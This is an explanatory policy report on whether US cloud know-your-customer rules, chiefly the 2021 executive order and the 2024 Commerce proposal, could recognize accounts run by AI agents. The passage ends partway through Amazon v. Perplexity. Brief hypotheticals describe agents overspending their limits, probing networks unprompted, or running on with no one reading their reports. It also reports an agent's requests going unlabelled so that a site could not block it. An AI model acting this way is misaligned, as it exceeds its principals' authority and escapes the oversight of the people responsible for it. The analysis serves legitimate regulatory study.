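# Whether cloud know-your-customer rules could recognize accounts operated by AI agents

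## Cloud accounts, identity checks and AI agents

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to establish who its customers are, before and while it serves them. Banks have been subject to such rules for decades. In January 2021 President Donald Trump ordered the US Commerce Department to draft similar rules for companies that rent out computers over the internet, and in January 2024 the department published a detailed proposal. Its drafters assumed that customers would be people or organizations. AI agents do not fit that assumption well, because they are programs that can sign up for a cloud account, pay for it and run it on somebody's behalf. It is an open question whether such rules could recognize an account operated by an agent.

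### What a cloud customer rents

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is rented computing, storage or networking on which customers can run software of their own choosing. Web email is different because the customer uses a program that the company has already chosen. *Executive Order 13984* (Trump, 2021; "the 2021 order") defines IaaS broadly, including free trials, servers that the provider helps to maintain, servers that it only keeps running, virtual servers that share one physical machine, and whole machines rented to a single customer. *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) reports that Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and Google held about two-thirds of a global market worth roughly $180 billion. Resellers buy capacity from such companies and sell it on.

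To rent anything, a customer needs an account. The 2021 order defines one as "a formal business relationship established to provide IaaS products to a person", with a record of the transactions. In daily use an account has four working parts:

- a contract, usually the standard terms that a customer accepts at sign-up;
- a payment method, such as a credit card, a bank account or a cryptocurrency wallet;
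- login credentials, typically an email address and password, for use in a web browser;
- access keys, which are long secret strings that a program attaches to its requests so that the provider's systems will carry them out without anybody logging in.

The contract leads to a party that a court can summon, and the payment method leads to a bank that may know more. Credentials and keys prove much less. A provider that receives a request with a valid key can identify the key and its account, but the key alone does not show whether an engineer typed the command, a timer triggered it or an AI model composed it.

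### Know your customer, from banks to servers

Allison and Triolo explain that many countries require banks to vet their customers and report suspicious transactions, to hinder money laundering and terrorist financing. In the United States, this vetting has two layers. A customer identification program (CIP) is a business's written procedure for collecting, verifying and keeping identity information about its customers. Customer due diligence also examines who owns a corporate customer and what business it does. Both layers could still change, even in banking. The law firm Perkins Coie describes an April 10, 2026 proposal by the Treasury's financial crimes bureau to reform banks' anti-money-laundering programs, and a May 19 executive order that proposed to strengthen both identification and due diligence.

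Bank know-your-customer (KYC) rules are a better model for vetting cloud customers than for reporting on their activity. A bank can see suspicious transactions because the money moves through its own books. A cloud provider that has checked a customer's passport still doesn't know what the rented server is doing, and the customer may have good reasons to keep that private, such as protecting trade secrets or its own users' privacy. Trump's order accordingly made identity checks, taken from bank KYC, the core duty. It addressed monitoring for abuse only through a possible exemption, which Commerce could grant to a provider or type of account that follows good security practice to deter misuse.

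### What an agent can do with an account

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal over many steps by using tools, accounts and money. Its principal is the person or organization it acts for. Software ran cloud accounts long before AI agents existed. For example, scripts make backups at midnight and add servers when traffic rises. But these scripts carry out decisions that somebody made in advance, whereas an agent chooses its next step as it goes. The operator of an account is whoever or whatever decides from day to day what the account does, and may differ from the account holder.

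Suppose a small software company in Lisbon tells an agent to put a new booking site online. The agent may then do three things.

An AI agent may open an account with a US provider by filling in the form, accepting the terms and answering the confirmation email. It may fund the account with a company's card or with a balance the company has given it to use. It may also run the account, which means starting servers, installing software, issuing new access keys and shutting down what it no longer needs.

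Different parties can open, fund and run a cloud account. An employee could open and fund an account in the ordinary way and then give an AI agent an access key, and the sign-up records would look exactly as they would if no agent existed. Or an agent could sign up for the account, after which the company's engineers run it by hand. Only the first is an agent-operated account, meaning one whose operator is an AI agent, whoever legally holds it. An identity check at sign-up covers the opening of the account and, through the payment details, part of its funding. It is harder for such a check to establish who runs the account afterwards, which determines whether the account is agent-operated.

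### Three senses of "recognize"

People who ask whether a KYC rule could recognize such an account may want any of three different things from it:

1. naming the person or organization responsible for the account;
2. recording that software operates the account;
3. showing whether humans still direct that software.

For the booking site, the first sense means that the provider's file leads to the Lisbon company and, if necessary, to the people who own or control it. The second sense means that the file, or a signal sent with the agent's requests, identifies the operator as an AI agent. If scripts counted as operators, the second sense would cover almost every large account, since almost all of them use some automation.

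The third is a matter of degree and can change over time. Somebody directs an agent if they set its goals and could in practice correct or stop it, even if they don't approve each step. The Lisbon company might direct the agent when it opens the account but not a year later, because the employee who gave the instructions has left and nobody reads the agent's reports. The card would still work, and nothing in the contract or the payment record would change.

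A cloud provider can know who holds an account without knowing whether an AI agent operates it or whether a person is directing that agent. It may have a company's registration number and not know that an agent is using the account. It may also be certain from the speed and pattern of requests that an agent is at work, but have a customer file that leads to a stolen identity. An investigator who wants to serve a subpoena needs a name, while a security team deciding how fast to react may care more that the operator is software. For those worried about agents running with nobody in charge, a correct name helps only if the named person is still paying attention.

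### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

The rule was a response to hackers, not AI agents. Chinese and Russian groups were renting servers inside the United States to carry out attacks or scan for weaknesses, which gave them a domestic internet address and let their traffic pass for American. The news site The Record reports that the National Security Agency, which hunts such groups abroad, is barred from monitoring American networks. In 2020 investigators uncovered the SolarWinds breach, in which operators linked to Russia got into the networks of the US and allied governments. According to Allison and Triolo, they did so partly by hijacking cloud services managed by Microsoft.

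Trump signed the 2021 order on January 19, his last full day in office. It responded to a concern that foreign hackers can rent a server, use it, move to another and destroy the evidence before US officials can obtain records through legal process, and that foreign resellers make it easier for them to get access unnoticed. To have the records ready in advance, Commerce was to propose regulations requiring US providers to verify the identity of any foreign person who obtains an account and keep information on that person's name, address, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses. A second set of powers, the "special measures", would let the department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreign persons, or for customers in countries that harbor a lot of malicious activity.

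All of this addresses the first sense of "recognize". The order covers "persons", which it defines as individuals or entities such as companies or associations, and does not mention software that might act for them. Its identity checks apply only to foreign persons, and anyone located in the United States counts as a US person regardless of nationality.

Trump gave Commerce 180 days, until July 2021, to publish proposed regulations. Joe Biden became president the day after the order, and his chief of staff immediately issued a regulatory freeze memorandum. The new administration had taken no formal position on the order when LexBlog reviewed it in early 2021. On September 24, 2021, the department took the smaller step of publishing an advance notice, which asks the public what a rule should look like before anyone drafts it. The effort then stalled amid what Allison and Triolo describe as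 pushback from industry.

Concern about AI revived the effort to regulate cloud accounts. On October 30, 2023, Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the safe development of AI. It directed Commerce to require cloud providers to keep records when a foreign person uses their machines to train certain large AI models. A White House (2023) letter to Congress presented the order as a further step under the declared emergency over foreign cyberattacks, which is also the basis for the 2021 order. The concern was AI that customers might build on rented servers, and nobody was yet asking about AI that rents servers itself.

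On January 29, 2024, Commerce published a single proposal to carry out both orders through its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also administers export controls. The bureau's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required providers and their foreign resellers to run customer identification programs, let the department use its special measures, and required the reports on AI training. The bureau's announcement, *Commerce Proposes Rule to Advance U.S. National Security Interests* (2024), set April 29, 2024 as the deadline for comments and noted that other industries already had similar KYC duties.

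On the day comments closed, Allison and Triolo wrote that the project now had three aims: keeping foreign hackers off US servers, stopping Chinese companies from renting the advanced chips that export controls forbid them to buy, and policing wider dangers from powerful new AI models. They expected some debate over exemptions but thought complaints from industry and allied governments were unlikely to stop the rule. Officials hoped to finish it before the end of the year.

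Trump returned to office on January 20, 2025, and revoked Biden's AI order the same day, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. He left his own 2021 order in place.

### The position in December 2026

As of December 5, 2026, the 2021 order is still in force and Commerce has not finalized the 2024 proposal. There is no sign that the department has formally withdrawn the proposal.

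There is good evidence that the 2021 order is still in force. Its legal basis is a national emergency that President Obama declared in 2015 and that the president must renew every year. When Trump renewed it in March 2026, his notice in the Federal Register (2026) listed the 2021 order among the steps taken under the emergency and named only Biden's October 2023 order as revoked.

The proposed rule's current status has to be pieced together from several sources. A March 2025 copy of *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI law, gives its status as proposed and not enacted. Digital Policy Alert's tracker page, *User Identification Requirement in Rule to Implement AI Executive Order*, shows no event after comments closed on April 29, 2024. Any plans for the rule would most naturally appear in the Unified Agenda, where federal agencies list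 the rules they are working on. Dobkin (2026), in *Trump's 2026 Unified Agenda*, dates the latest edition to early July and notes that the administration seems to have chosen to publish only one this year. The agenda separates active rules, which agencies expect to advance within twelve months, from long-term ones, for which they expect no proposed or final rule in that time. The Commerce Department's *2026 Unified Agenda of Regulations* (2026), published on August 14, covers the period up to October 31, 2026.

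The trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg listed several dozen rules from Commerce's part of that agenda as short-term, long-term, completed or withdrawn. The cloud identity rule is not among them. It was also missing from the firm's summary of the spring 2025 agenda, which included a different cloud rule, on services from suppliers controlled by foreign adversaries. The bureau was still planning other rules, and Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews Replacement for AI Diffusion Rule, New Tech Controls* (2025) counted more than 20 new rulemakings in the bureau's spring 2025 plans. Because the firm selects what matters to its trading clients, a missing entry is weak evidence about whether the rule has been withdrawn. It is somewhat better evidence that nobody at Commerce has been pushing the rule forward, so the rule is probably best described as dormant.

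The rule can stay unfinished for a long time because Trump's order set a deadline for proposing regulations but none for finishing them. The order also barred Commerce from requiring special measures until 180 days after the identity rule becomes final. For now, no regulation under the 2021 order binds any cloud provider. Providers ask for names, addresses and other basic details when customers open accounts, but for their own purposes and in their own ways.

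A newer rule, easily confused with this one, covers overseas data centers that rent out advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on November 19, 2026 as an interim final rule, which is binding while the agency still collects comments. Exporters now need a license to ship such chips to a data center if they know it will supply significant computing power to companies with headquarters, or a parent company, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that these countries include China. Data centers must look into who their customers are and who owns them. The law firm Wiley Rein's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) describes the rule as a sharp change, because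 the bureau had held since 2009 that renting out computing power was not an export.

The November rule is a kind of KYC, but it does not carry out the 2024 proposal. It amends the export regulations, whereas the proposal would add a subpart to a different part of the federal code. The rule also applies only above a threshold of computing power far beyond that of an ordinary rented server. It affects the proposal indirectly, by covering export control, one of the three aims that Allison and Triolo listed. A second aim, reports on AI training, lost its basis when Trump revoked Biden's order. The remaining aim is roughly what Trump wanted in 2021, a way to find out who is behind a server while they can still be traced.

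That need remains, and Commerce could take up the proposal again without a new presidential order. Congress could also revive the idea through cloud access bills such as the Remote Access Security Act, which would write controls on remotely rented computing into statute. The 2024 text gives drafters of any new version a detailed US design for cloud identity checks, with definitions, a list of records and procedures for doubtful cases. However, it was written before anyone had to consider applicants that are programs.

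## What the 2024 proposal would record about an account

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote about AI at length in the 2024 proposal, mainly as something foreign customers might train on rented machines and then use in attacks. It did not address agents that open, pay for or run accounts, so what follows about agents is an interpretation of the proposal's wording, not a position Commerce has taken.

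As a test case, suppose the Lisbon company that wants a booking site has two Portuguese founders, who live in Lisbon and each own half of it. The company's AI agent fills in the sign-up form on a US provider's website.

### Who can be a customer

The proposal keeps the 2021 order's definition of an account as a formal business relationship with a person, who may be an individual or an entity. Other definitions in § 7.301 settle who that can be:

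- An individual is "any natural person", meaning a human being.
- An entity is a partnership, association, trust, joint venture, corporation, group, subgroup "or other organization".
- A customer is an individual or entity that contracts with a provider to create or maintain an account.
- A beneficial owner is an individual who exercises substantial control over a customer, or who owns or controls at least 25 percent of it.

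Software is plainly not an individual. Calling it an entity would probably require reading the word "group" to include a team of cooperating agents. That reading is weak because the closing phrase "or other organization" implies that a group is a kind of organization. Customers that are not individuals must also give the jurisdiction under whose laws they exist and the names of their beneficial owners, and a team of programs has neither.

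Two other definitions support this. The proposal defines an "AI system" as any "data system, software, hardware, application, tool, or utility" that runs at least partly on AI, which treats such systems as tools. It also defines "availability" as reliable access to information for "an authorized person or system". The definition of a customer mentions only persons, although the drafters evidently knew how to include systems when they wanted to.

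The Lisbon company is therefore the customer, and its agent is a tool for filling in the form, much like a web browser. The proposal does not address whether the company is bound when its agent clicks "accept", which is a matter of contract law.

An agent cannot be a beneficial owner either, because only an individual can. This would be true even if the agent made every decision in a company that no human controlled. The definition also concerns control over the *customer*, not the account. An employee in Lisbon who supervises the agent could have complete control of the servers but none over the company, and so would not be a beneficial owner. The bureau asked for comments on what "substantial control" should mean, but a broader meaning would include more of the people who run the company, not necessarily those who run its servers.

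### The exit for US persons

A provider would first have to determine whether the customer and all its beneficial owners are US persons. If they are, none of the proposal's rules would apply to the account, so the provider would not have to keep a file on it, check it again later or ask about new owners.

US persons are citizens, permanent residents, entities organized under US law (including their foreign branches) and any person located in the United States. Because the test covers both the company and its owners, the results can be surprising:

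- A Delaware company with two American owners leaves the rule, however many agents run its servers.
- If the Lisbon founders set up a Delaware company and own it from Portugal, the company passes but its owners do not, so the rule applies.
- If the founders then move to Boston, they become US persons by location, and the account leaves the rule.
- If five people in Portugal each own 20 percent of a Delaware company and leave an American to run it, none of the five reaches the 25 percent threshold. The American is then probably the only beneficial owner, and the account leaves the rule.

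The proposal is inconsistent about how carefully a provider must check whether a customer is a US person. In the preamble, the Bureau of Industry and Security says providers would not have to verify the identity of customers whose accounts were opened "by or on behalf of a U.S. person". The stricter rule text requires "reasonable due diligence" on anyone who claims to be a US person, and one paragraph exempts these customers only if the provider "verifies" the claim with the same methods it uses for foreigners.

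In practice the strict reading may be hard to avoid. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition (2024), a trade group whose members include cloud providers, web hosts and domain registrars, argued in its comments that anyone on the internet could be a foreign customer, so a provider can be confident that someone is not foreign only by verifying everyone. The coalition wanted the rule withdrawn and had reason to stress the burden, but its logic is sound, because a provider can make little use of an exemption for Americans until it knows which customers are American. The bureau saw at least part of this difficulty, and asked whether the required data would let providers tell foreign customers from others and whether providers should have to delete the data once they had established that an account was wholly American.

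Checking who owns a US company has become harder since 2024. FinCEN, the Treasury's financial crimes bureau, used to require many companies to report their beneficial owners. An interim rule of March 26, 2025 exempted all domestic companies, leaving only about 20,000 foreign ones, and FinCEN has since made the change final, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *FinCEN Permanently Eliminates BOI Reporting Requirements for US Companies and US Persons*. Nobody can now count on a current federal record of who owns a Delaware company, so a provider would have to rely on what the company or its agent chose to send.

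An agent's own location should not affect the test. Software is not a person, so running an agent on a server in Virginia does not make the agent, or the Lisbon company that sent it, a "person located in the United States". But the agent's requests would come from an American IP address, and a provider that used such addresses as evidence of nationality could mistake the company for an American customer.

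The exemption may also be difficult to reverse. According to the preamble, it ends if the account gains a foreign beneficial owner or if the customer resells part of the account to a foreign person. But the duty to tell the provider about new owners does not apply to exempt accounts. Read literally, the proposal does not require an American customer to report the change that would end its exemption, although a careful provider could require this in its standard terms. Handing the account to an agent does not end the exemption, so an agent-operated account that belongs wholly to US persons would stay outside the identification rules for as long as its ownership stayed American.

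### What a foreign company would have to supply

The Lisbon company does not qualify for the exemption, so the provider would have to collect details about it and each foreign beneficial owner. The table covers the company's file from sign-up to closure. The third column is an interpretation, because the proposal does not address an agent filling in the form.

| Item | What the proposal requires | What the file would hold if the agent filled in the form | What it helps to show |
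|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Business name and any other names the company uses | The Lisbon company's names | Who is responsible |
| Address | Principal place of business, country of organization, and locations from which the customer will use the product | An address in Lisbon; Portugal; and Lisbon again, or the site of the agent's server | Who is responsible |
| Beneficial owners | Their names, and the same details for each foreign owner | The two founders | Who is responsible |
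| Payment | Means and source, such as a card number, bank account, transaction identifier or crypto wallet | The company's card, or a balance that the agent may spend | Who is responsible |
| Email and telephone | Contact details | The company's details, or an inbox and number that only the agent answers | Who is responsible, if a human answers |
| Internet addresses | Each address used for access or administration, with dates and times | Addresses of the data center where the agent runs, at any hour of the day | A weak hint that software operates the account |
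| Verification | Documents, other methods, or both | A company registration and the founders' passports, uploaded by the agent | Who is responsible |
| Signatories | More about the individuals involved, in doubtful cases | A founder's name, or an admission that no human signed | Who is responsible, and possibly that an agent applied |
| Use while checks are pending | Terms such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring | A note of the limits on the account | Possibly that software operates it |
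| New beneficial owners | Notice from the customer | Nothing, if only the operator changes | Who is responsible |
| Retention | At least two years after closure or last access | The whole file, for as long as the agent stays active and two years more | Who was responsible |
| Annual certification | The provider's procedures and totals, sent to Commerce | Nothing specific to the company | Nothing about a single account |

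Nearly every item the 2024 proposal would record helps identify the responsible company or its owners. The form has no field for who or what operates the account, or for whether a human directs the operator.

The proposal does require one continuing record of activity inside an account, which lists the internet addresses used to reach it and the date and time of each access or administrative action. Trump's order tied these records to the continuing verification of a foreign person's "ownership" of the account, and the bureau widened this to "ownership or control". In context, the purpose is to confirm that the named customer still has the account, for instance that a thief has not taken it over. An agent that works with the customer's permission leaves the customer in control in that sense, so the provider would have nothing to correct. A provider could still argue from the word "control"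 that it should find out who gives the commands.

The logs would also be ambiguous. Requests from a data center at four in the morning suggest automation, but a backup script produces the same pattern. An agent on an employee's laptop could use the same home internet address as the employee. The proposal would require addresses and times but not the content of commands, which might distinguish an agent from a script.

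The only other information about use is the location, or locations, from which the customer "will" use the product. The customer must predict this at sign-up, which is hard if an agent will operate the account. For example, a company in Lisbon may use an agent that runs in Virginia and calls an AI model hosted somewhere else. The proposal does not settle which location counts. The company could honestly answer "Virginia", which could reveal that the operator is a program on a distant server, or "Lisbon", which would not.

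The proposal requires all these details "prior to opening an Account", but most of the accesses that must be logged can only happen afterwards. The sensible reading is that the provider records the IP address used to apply for the account and then logs later accesses. This log would be the only part of the file that changes from day to day without anyone reporting a change.

The list is a minimum. Providers could require more information if they needed it to verify a foreign customer's identity, and the bureau asked whether the list should be longer. A provider could therefore ask whether an agent was filling in the form, but it would have to justify the question as a way of establishing who the customer is, and its competitors would not have to ask it. Trump's order also required a national identification number, but the bureau dropped it as too burdensome and unnecessary for verification.

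### Checking the answers

The provider must form "a reasonable belief that it knows the true identity of each customer". It may use documents, other methods or both. The proposal does not name acceptable documents or databases. Each provider would set these out in its own customer identification program (CIP), fitted to its size, products and risks. The Bureau of Industry and Security asked whether to require particular methods, such as verifying an email address or a payment, and whether to accept digital forms of identification.

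An agent could pass many of these checks without deceiving anyone. It could upload the company's registration and the founders' passports, click the link in a confirmation email and approve a small test payment. If the documents are valid and the card works, the provider has good reason to believe that the Lisbon company exists and that the two founders own it.

The required fields would establish who the customer is, but none would record the authority of whoever fills in the form, so a provider would have weaker grounds to believe that the company sent the agent. A dishonest employee or a stranger could also submit the same papers. But a provider can at least compare a human who applies in person or by video with a passport photograph, whereas an agent has no face to compare. An agent working for a thief could create a file that appears to be in order for a company that knew nothing of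 the account. The proposal addresses compromised identities mainly through redress, by requiring each provider to have measures for customers whose information someone may have misused.

The proposal's extra checks on companies come closest to addressing the question of authority. A CIP must describe when the provider will seek further information about "individuals and beneficial owners of the Account, including signatories". A signatory is a person who signs for an organization. If a provider asked the Lisbon company who had signed, it might learn that an agent had accepted the terms and that no human had read them.

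A provider would seldom run the extra checks, because they apply only if the ordinary methods fail or leave the provider in doubt about who the customer is. A well-run company whose agent submits complete, genuine papers gives no cause for doubt, so the extra checks would mostly uncover agents whose paperwork is poor. Even then, the provider would be trying to verify the company, and could stop once a founder confirmed the application.

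The proposal is also not quite consistent about whether a customer could use an account before verification is complete. One paragraph places verification before opening, but another requires each CIP to state the terms on which a customer may use an account while checks continue, such as "restricted permission or enhanced monitoring". The bureau asked for comments on whether to allow this at all, and it set no maximum period. Providers would only have to tell Commerce how many foreign customers' accounts remained unverified, when each one began and when they would shut it off if the customer was never verified.

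The length of this waiting period matters more with agents, because an agent can do in an hour work that an employee might spread over a week. The booking site could be live, with paying visitors, before anyone had checked a passport. However, "enhanced monitoring" is one of the few points where the identification rules would have a provider examine an account's activity, and the provider might notice that software was operating the account. The monitoring would be prompted by doubts about the customer's identity, and the provider could stop once it had resolved them.

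### After the account opens

The provider must require customers to report new beneficial owners and must check from time to time that its information is still accurate. The Lisbon company would have to report a third founder who bought 30 percent of it, but not a handover of the account from an engineer to an agent, because the owners would be the same.

If the company later stopped paying attention to its agent, a periodic check would still find the company's name, address, card and two founders correct. The file would not show that humans had stopped directing the agent, but an investigator could use it to find someone to call and ask.

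The proposal is less clear about beneficial owners who leave a customer than about those who join. The rule on notice mentions only customers that add beneficial owners. The form that providers send to Commerce also mentions owners who leave, as an example of the changes that a provider's procedures should cover. The departure of the only individual with substantial control is much more informative than the arrival of a new investor. A redraft would need to specify whether the customer must report such a departure.

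The proposal would require providers to keep identifying information, a copy or description of any documents, the results of other checks and an explanation of how they resolved any serious discrepancy. They would have to keep these records for at least two years after the account was closed or last accessed. If a person abandons an account, that period starts when they stop logging in, but an agent that nobody has told to stop may keep logging in indefinitely. The period might then never start, and the provider would have to keep the file. This effect is probably accidental, but it would help investigators, who would still have a name for an account that everybody at the company had forgotten.

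Providers would keep these records, whose stated purpose is to help with law enforcement requests, and Commerce would not routinely receive them. Instead, the department would get an annual certification describing how the provider verifies foreign customers and detects malicious activity. The certification would also give the number of customers, list foreign resellers, and account for customers whose identity the provider could not verify. It would not include the number of agent-operated accounts. The department could also demand a copy of the provider's written CIP within ten days.

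One part of the annual certification might still require providers to consider AI agents. Providers must attest that they have updated their CIPs for changes in the "threat landscape", which the proposal defines as the geopolitical, economic and technological factors that bear on forming a reasonable belief about a customer's identity. Programs that can complete a sign-up form, answer the follow-up emails and produce convincing paperwork are one such technological factor. A provider could hardly certify in 2026 that it had found nothing about agents worth addressing. But it would only have to address how agents make it harder to establish who the customer is. It could meet the requirement by tightening its document checks and changing nothing else.

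Trump's order allowed an exemption from most of this recordkeeping. A provider that qualified by running an approved abuse deterrence program would not have to keep the identification records.

### Resellers and orchestrators

A reseller account is one whose holder will offer the IaaS products to somebody else, "in whole or in part". The bureau would treat US resellers as providers, so they would need their own CIP. A company that only resells could instead adopt the original provider's program by agreement.

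Foreign resellers are harder for Commerce to reach directly, so the duties would fall on the US provider. The provider would have to make sure each foreign reseller ran an adequate CIP, send Commerce a copy on request, and include the reseller in its annual certifications. If the provider had evidence that a reseller had no working program, or was making no good-faith effort to prevent abuse, it would have to take steps to close the reseller's account. If it knew the reseller had not fixed the problem, it would have 30 days to end the relationship.

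These rules matter for a newer kind of intermediary. An orchestrator is a platform that vouches for its signed-in user so that an agent can open accounts with other providers. Cloudflare (2026), which runs a large network for hosting and protecting websites, announced such an arrangement with the payments company Stripe on April 30. It works in this order:

1. The user signs in to Stripe and gives an agent a task.
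2. The agent searches a catalog of services and picks one from Cloudflare.
3. Stripe attests to the user's identity. If the user's email address has no Cloudflare account, Cloudflare creates one. If it has one, the user is asked to grant access.
4. Cloudflare returns credentials that the agent can use.
5. Stripe supplies a payment token, which lets Cloudflare bill the user without the agent ever handling a card number. By default, the agent can spend no more than $100 a month with any one provider.

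A human must accept Cloudflare's terms, but nobody needs to take part in the rest of the setup. Cloudflare will let any platform with signed-in users play Stripe's role.

Stripe probably does not count as a reseller in this arrangement, because reselling requires an account obtained in order to offer the products to others. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2024) similarly reads "foreign reseller" as a foreign person with a formal business relationship with the provider to resell its product to third parties. Here Cloudflare opens the account for the user, who accepts Cloudflare's terms and pays its charges, while Stripe introduces the customer and handles the money. Stripe arguably "offers" Cloudflare's products by listing them in its catalog, but it does not obtain them first.

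The opposite would be true if a coding platform rented servers in its own name and let each user's agent work on a share of them, as many could. The platform would then be a reseller, because it would be offering the product onward "in part". If it were based abroad, its US provider would have to make it identify its users. Two agents doing the same work for the same Lisbon company could therefore fall under different CIPs, one run by a provider and the other by a reseller, depending only on who held the account.

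If the orchestrator is not a reseller, it has no duties under the proposal, and Cloudflare has to verify the Lisbon company itself. Cloudflare could try to rely on an attestation from Stripe, since the proposal lets providers choose non-documentary methods and another company's attestation might be one. But the proposal does not specify when a provider may rely on another company's check. Its clause on sharing programs lets resellers adopt the original provider's CIP, and no equivalent clause lets a provider use an orchestrator's.

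An orchestrator that had checked a company's registration and its owners' identities could supply most of what the proposal requires. Another might know its signed-in users only by an email address and password, so vouching for them would add little. Cloudflare would still need the Lisbon company's legal name, address and beneficial owners before it opened the account.

### Trial accounts

Free trials count as IaaS products in the proposal, as they did in Trump's order, so a provider could not avoid the identification rules by offering the first month free. The drafters had good reason to include trials, because a hacker can misuse a free server as easily as a paid one.

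Cloudflare has since introduced a kind of trial that the proposal's drafters are unlikely to have expected. In *Temporary Cloudflare Accounts for AI agents*, Chatterjee, Martinho and Irvine-Broque explain that an agent can now put a website or program online without signing up, by adding one option to the usual command. Cloudflare creates a temporary account and gives the agent's software an access token and a link that the agent can pass to a human. Anyone who follows the link within 60 minutes can sign up or sign in and keep the account, with everything the agent has built. Otherwise Cloudflare deletes the account.

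Cloudflare's service probably falls within the definition of an IaaS product. Customers do not control the operating system, as they typically would on a rented server, but they can run code of their own choosing, which is the main test. In the preamble, the bureau also counted content delivery networks, which keep copies of websites close to their visitors, as IaaS. The Internet Infrastructure Coalition replied that customers cannot run software on these networks in any meaningful way. The bureau left out domain name registration, so if an agent registers a domain and puts a site on it in one session, the rule could cover only the second step.

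The harder problem is whether a temporary account counts as an "account". On one reading it does not, because there is no formal business relationship with a person until somebody claims it. The provider would then have no duty to identify anyone during the first hour. Unless Cloudflare's own limits prevented it, an agent could use one temporary account after another, and Cloudflare would delete each one before the identification rules applied.

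On the other reading, the agent opens the account for whoever sent it, and the mention of trials shows that the drafters wanted such accounts covered. Cloudflare would then need a foreign customer's name, address, payment details and beneficial owners before the agent could put anything online. Because Cloudflare could not know in advance which agents worked for foreigners, it would have to ask them all, which would defeat the accounts' purpose. This reading fits the rule's aim better, but the definition of an account refers to a formal relationship and a person, which favors the first reading.

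The clause on use during verification does not resolve the conflict, although an hour on a limited account looks much like "restricted permission". The clause applies to a provider that is trying to verify a customer's identity. With a temporary account there may be nothing to verify yet, because nobody has given Cloudflare a name.

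## The view that naming the responsible organization is enough

A provider may need to know only which organization is responsible for an account. On this view, an AI agent is an instrument, like a script or a web browser, and whatever it does with an account counts as the act of the company that sent it. The customer file exists so that an investigator can find that company and serve it with a subpoena or other legal process. If the file leads to the Lisbon company, a box marked "operated by AI" would add nothing.

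Vehicle registration works similarly. The register holds the name of a car's keeper, and the police ask the keeper who was driving. The Lisbon company could explain much more about its agent than a cloud provider could, including which AI model it uses, what instructions the founders gave it and who was supposed to read its reports. A company that expects to answer for its agent also has a good reason to supervise it. Requiring the agent to be listed separately could weaken that incentive if it encouraged companies to blame the software.

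### Software that makes contracts

American contract law already covers transactions made by software. Every state except New York, which has its own law, has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model statute from 1999. The act defines an "electronic agent" as a program or other automated means that someone uses to start or respond to a transaction without a human reviewing each step. Two such agents can form a contract between their users even if no human knew about the deal or read its terms.

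Under the federal counterpart, the E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court cannot refuse to enforce a contract solely because an electronic agent helped to make it. The act covers foreign as well as interstate commerce, so it can apply to a contract between the Lisbon company and a US provider. The company could not escape the provider's terms merely by showing that its agent had clicked "accept".

E-SIGN, however, protects the contract only if the program's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind. UETA likewise attributes an electronic record to a person if it was that person's act. A provider may prove this in any manner, for example by showing that a security procedure worked. A company email address, a working card and a correct passcode would all help. But if a thief had sent the agent with copies of the founders' passports, neither statute would bind the company. Someone must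 therefore prove who sent an agent before contract law can assign its acts to that person or organization.

The official commentary on UETA justifies holding users responsible by describing a program as a tool with no will of its own. Courts had reasoned similarly long before. In *State Farm v. Bockhorst* (1972), a federal appeals court held an insurer to a policy that its computer had reinstated by mistake, on the ground that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to. This reasoning fits an AI agent less well, since the agent may choose a step that nobody specified. UETA's drafters foresaw programs that would learn from experience and act autonomously, and left it to the courts to adapt the definition. The result would probably be the same, because a company that benefits from letting software make choices has a weak claim to be excused when those choices are bad.

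### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

The word "agent" is misleading here, because in common law an agent is a person who agrees to act for another person and under that person's control. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of the case law, treats computer programs as instruments of the people who use them. A program cannot be an agent in this sense because it cannot agree to anything or owe anyone a duty.

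This matters when an AI agent exceeds its instructions. Suppose the Lisbon founders tell their agent to spend at most $50 a month and it orders servers for $500. If an employee had done this, a court would ask whether the company had authorized the order, or had at least led the provider to believe that the employee could place it. Those rules, which divide the risk between a company and the people who deal with it, do not apply directly to a program, although a court might apply them by analogy. It would be simpler to treat the order as the company's own, as if a founder had typed it. That would make the company's responsibility stricter, which supports the view that naming the company is enough.

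The claim that an agent's acts always bind its principal is weaker outside contract law. Most serious crimes require intent or at least knowledge, and a company whose agent starts probing other people's networks without being told to may have neither. Whether the company must pay for the damage depends on other rules, such as negligence. Defenders of the view can accept this, because a subpoena does not require guilt. The customer file only has to identify a party that must answer questions, and a court can decide later who is to blame.

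### The ruling in *Amazon v. Perplexity*

In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, also treated an AI agent as a tool in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*. The case concerned Comet, a web browser made by the AI company Perplexity, which has an optional AI agent called the Assistant. When a user asks for a product on Amazon, the Assistant takes screenshots of the browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions for navigating the site. The Assistant can do this inside the user's password-protected account.

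Amazon told Perplexity both before and after Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products were not allowed in its store. Perplexity chose not to label Comet's requests with a "user-agent string" showing that an agent was active, a label that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal anti-hacking law, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district judge granted a preliminary injunction that would have kept the Assistant out of the store while the case continued.

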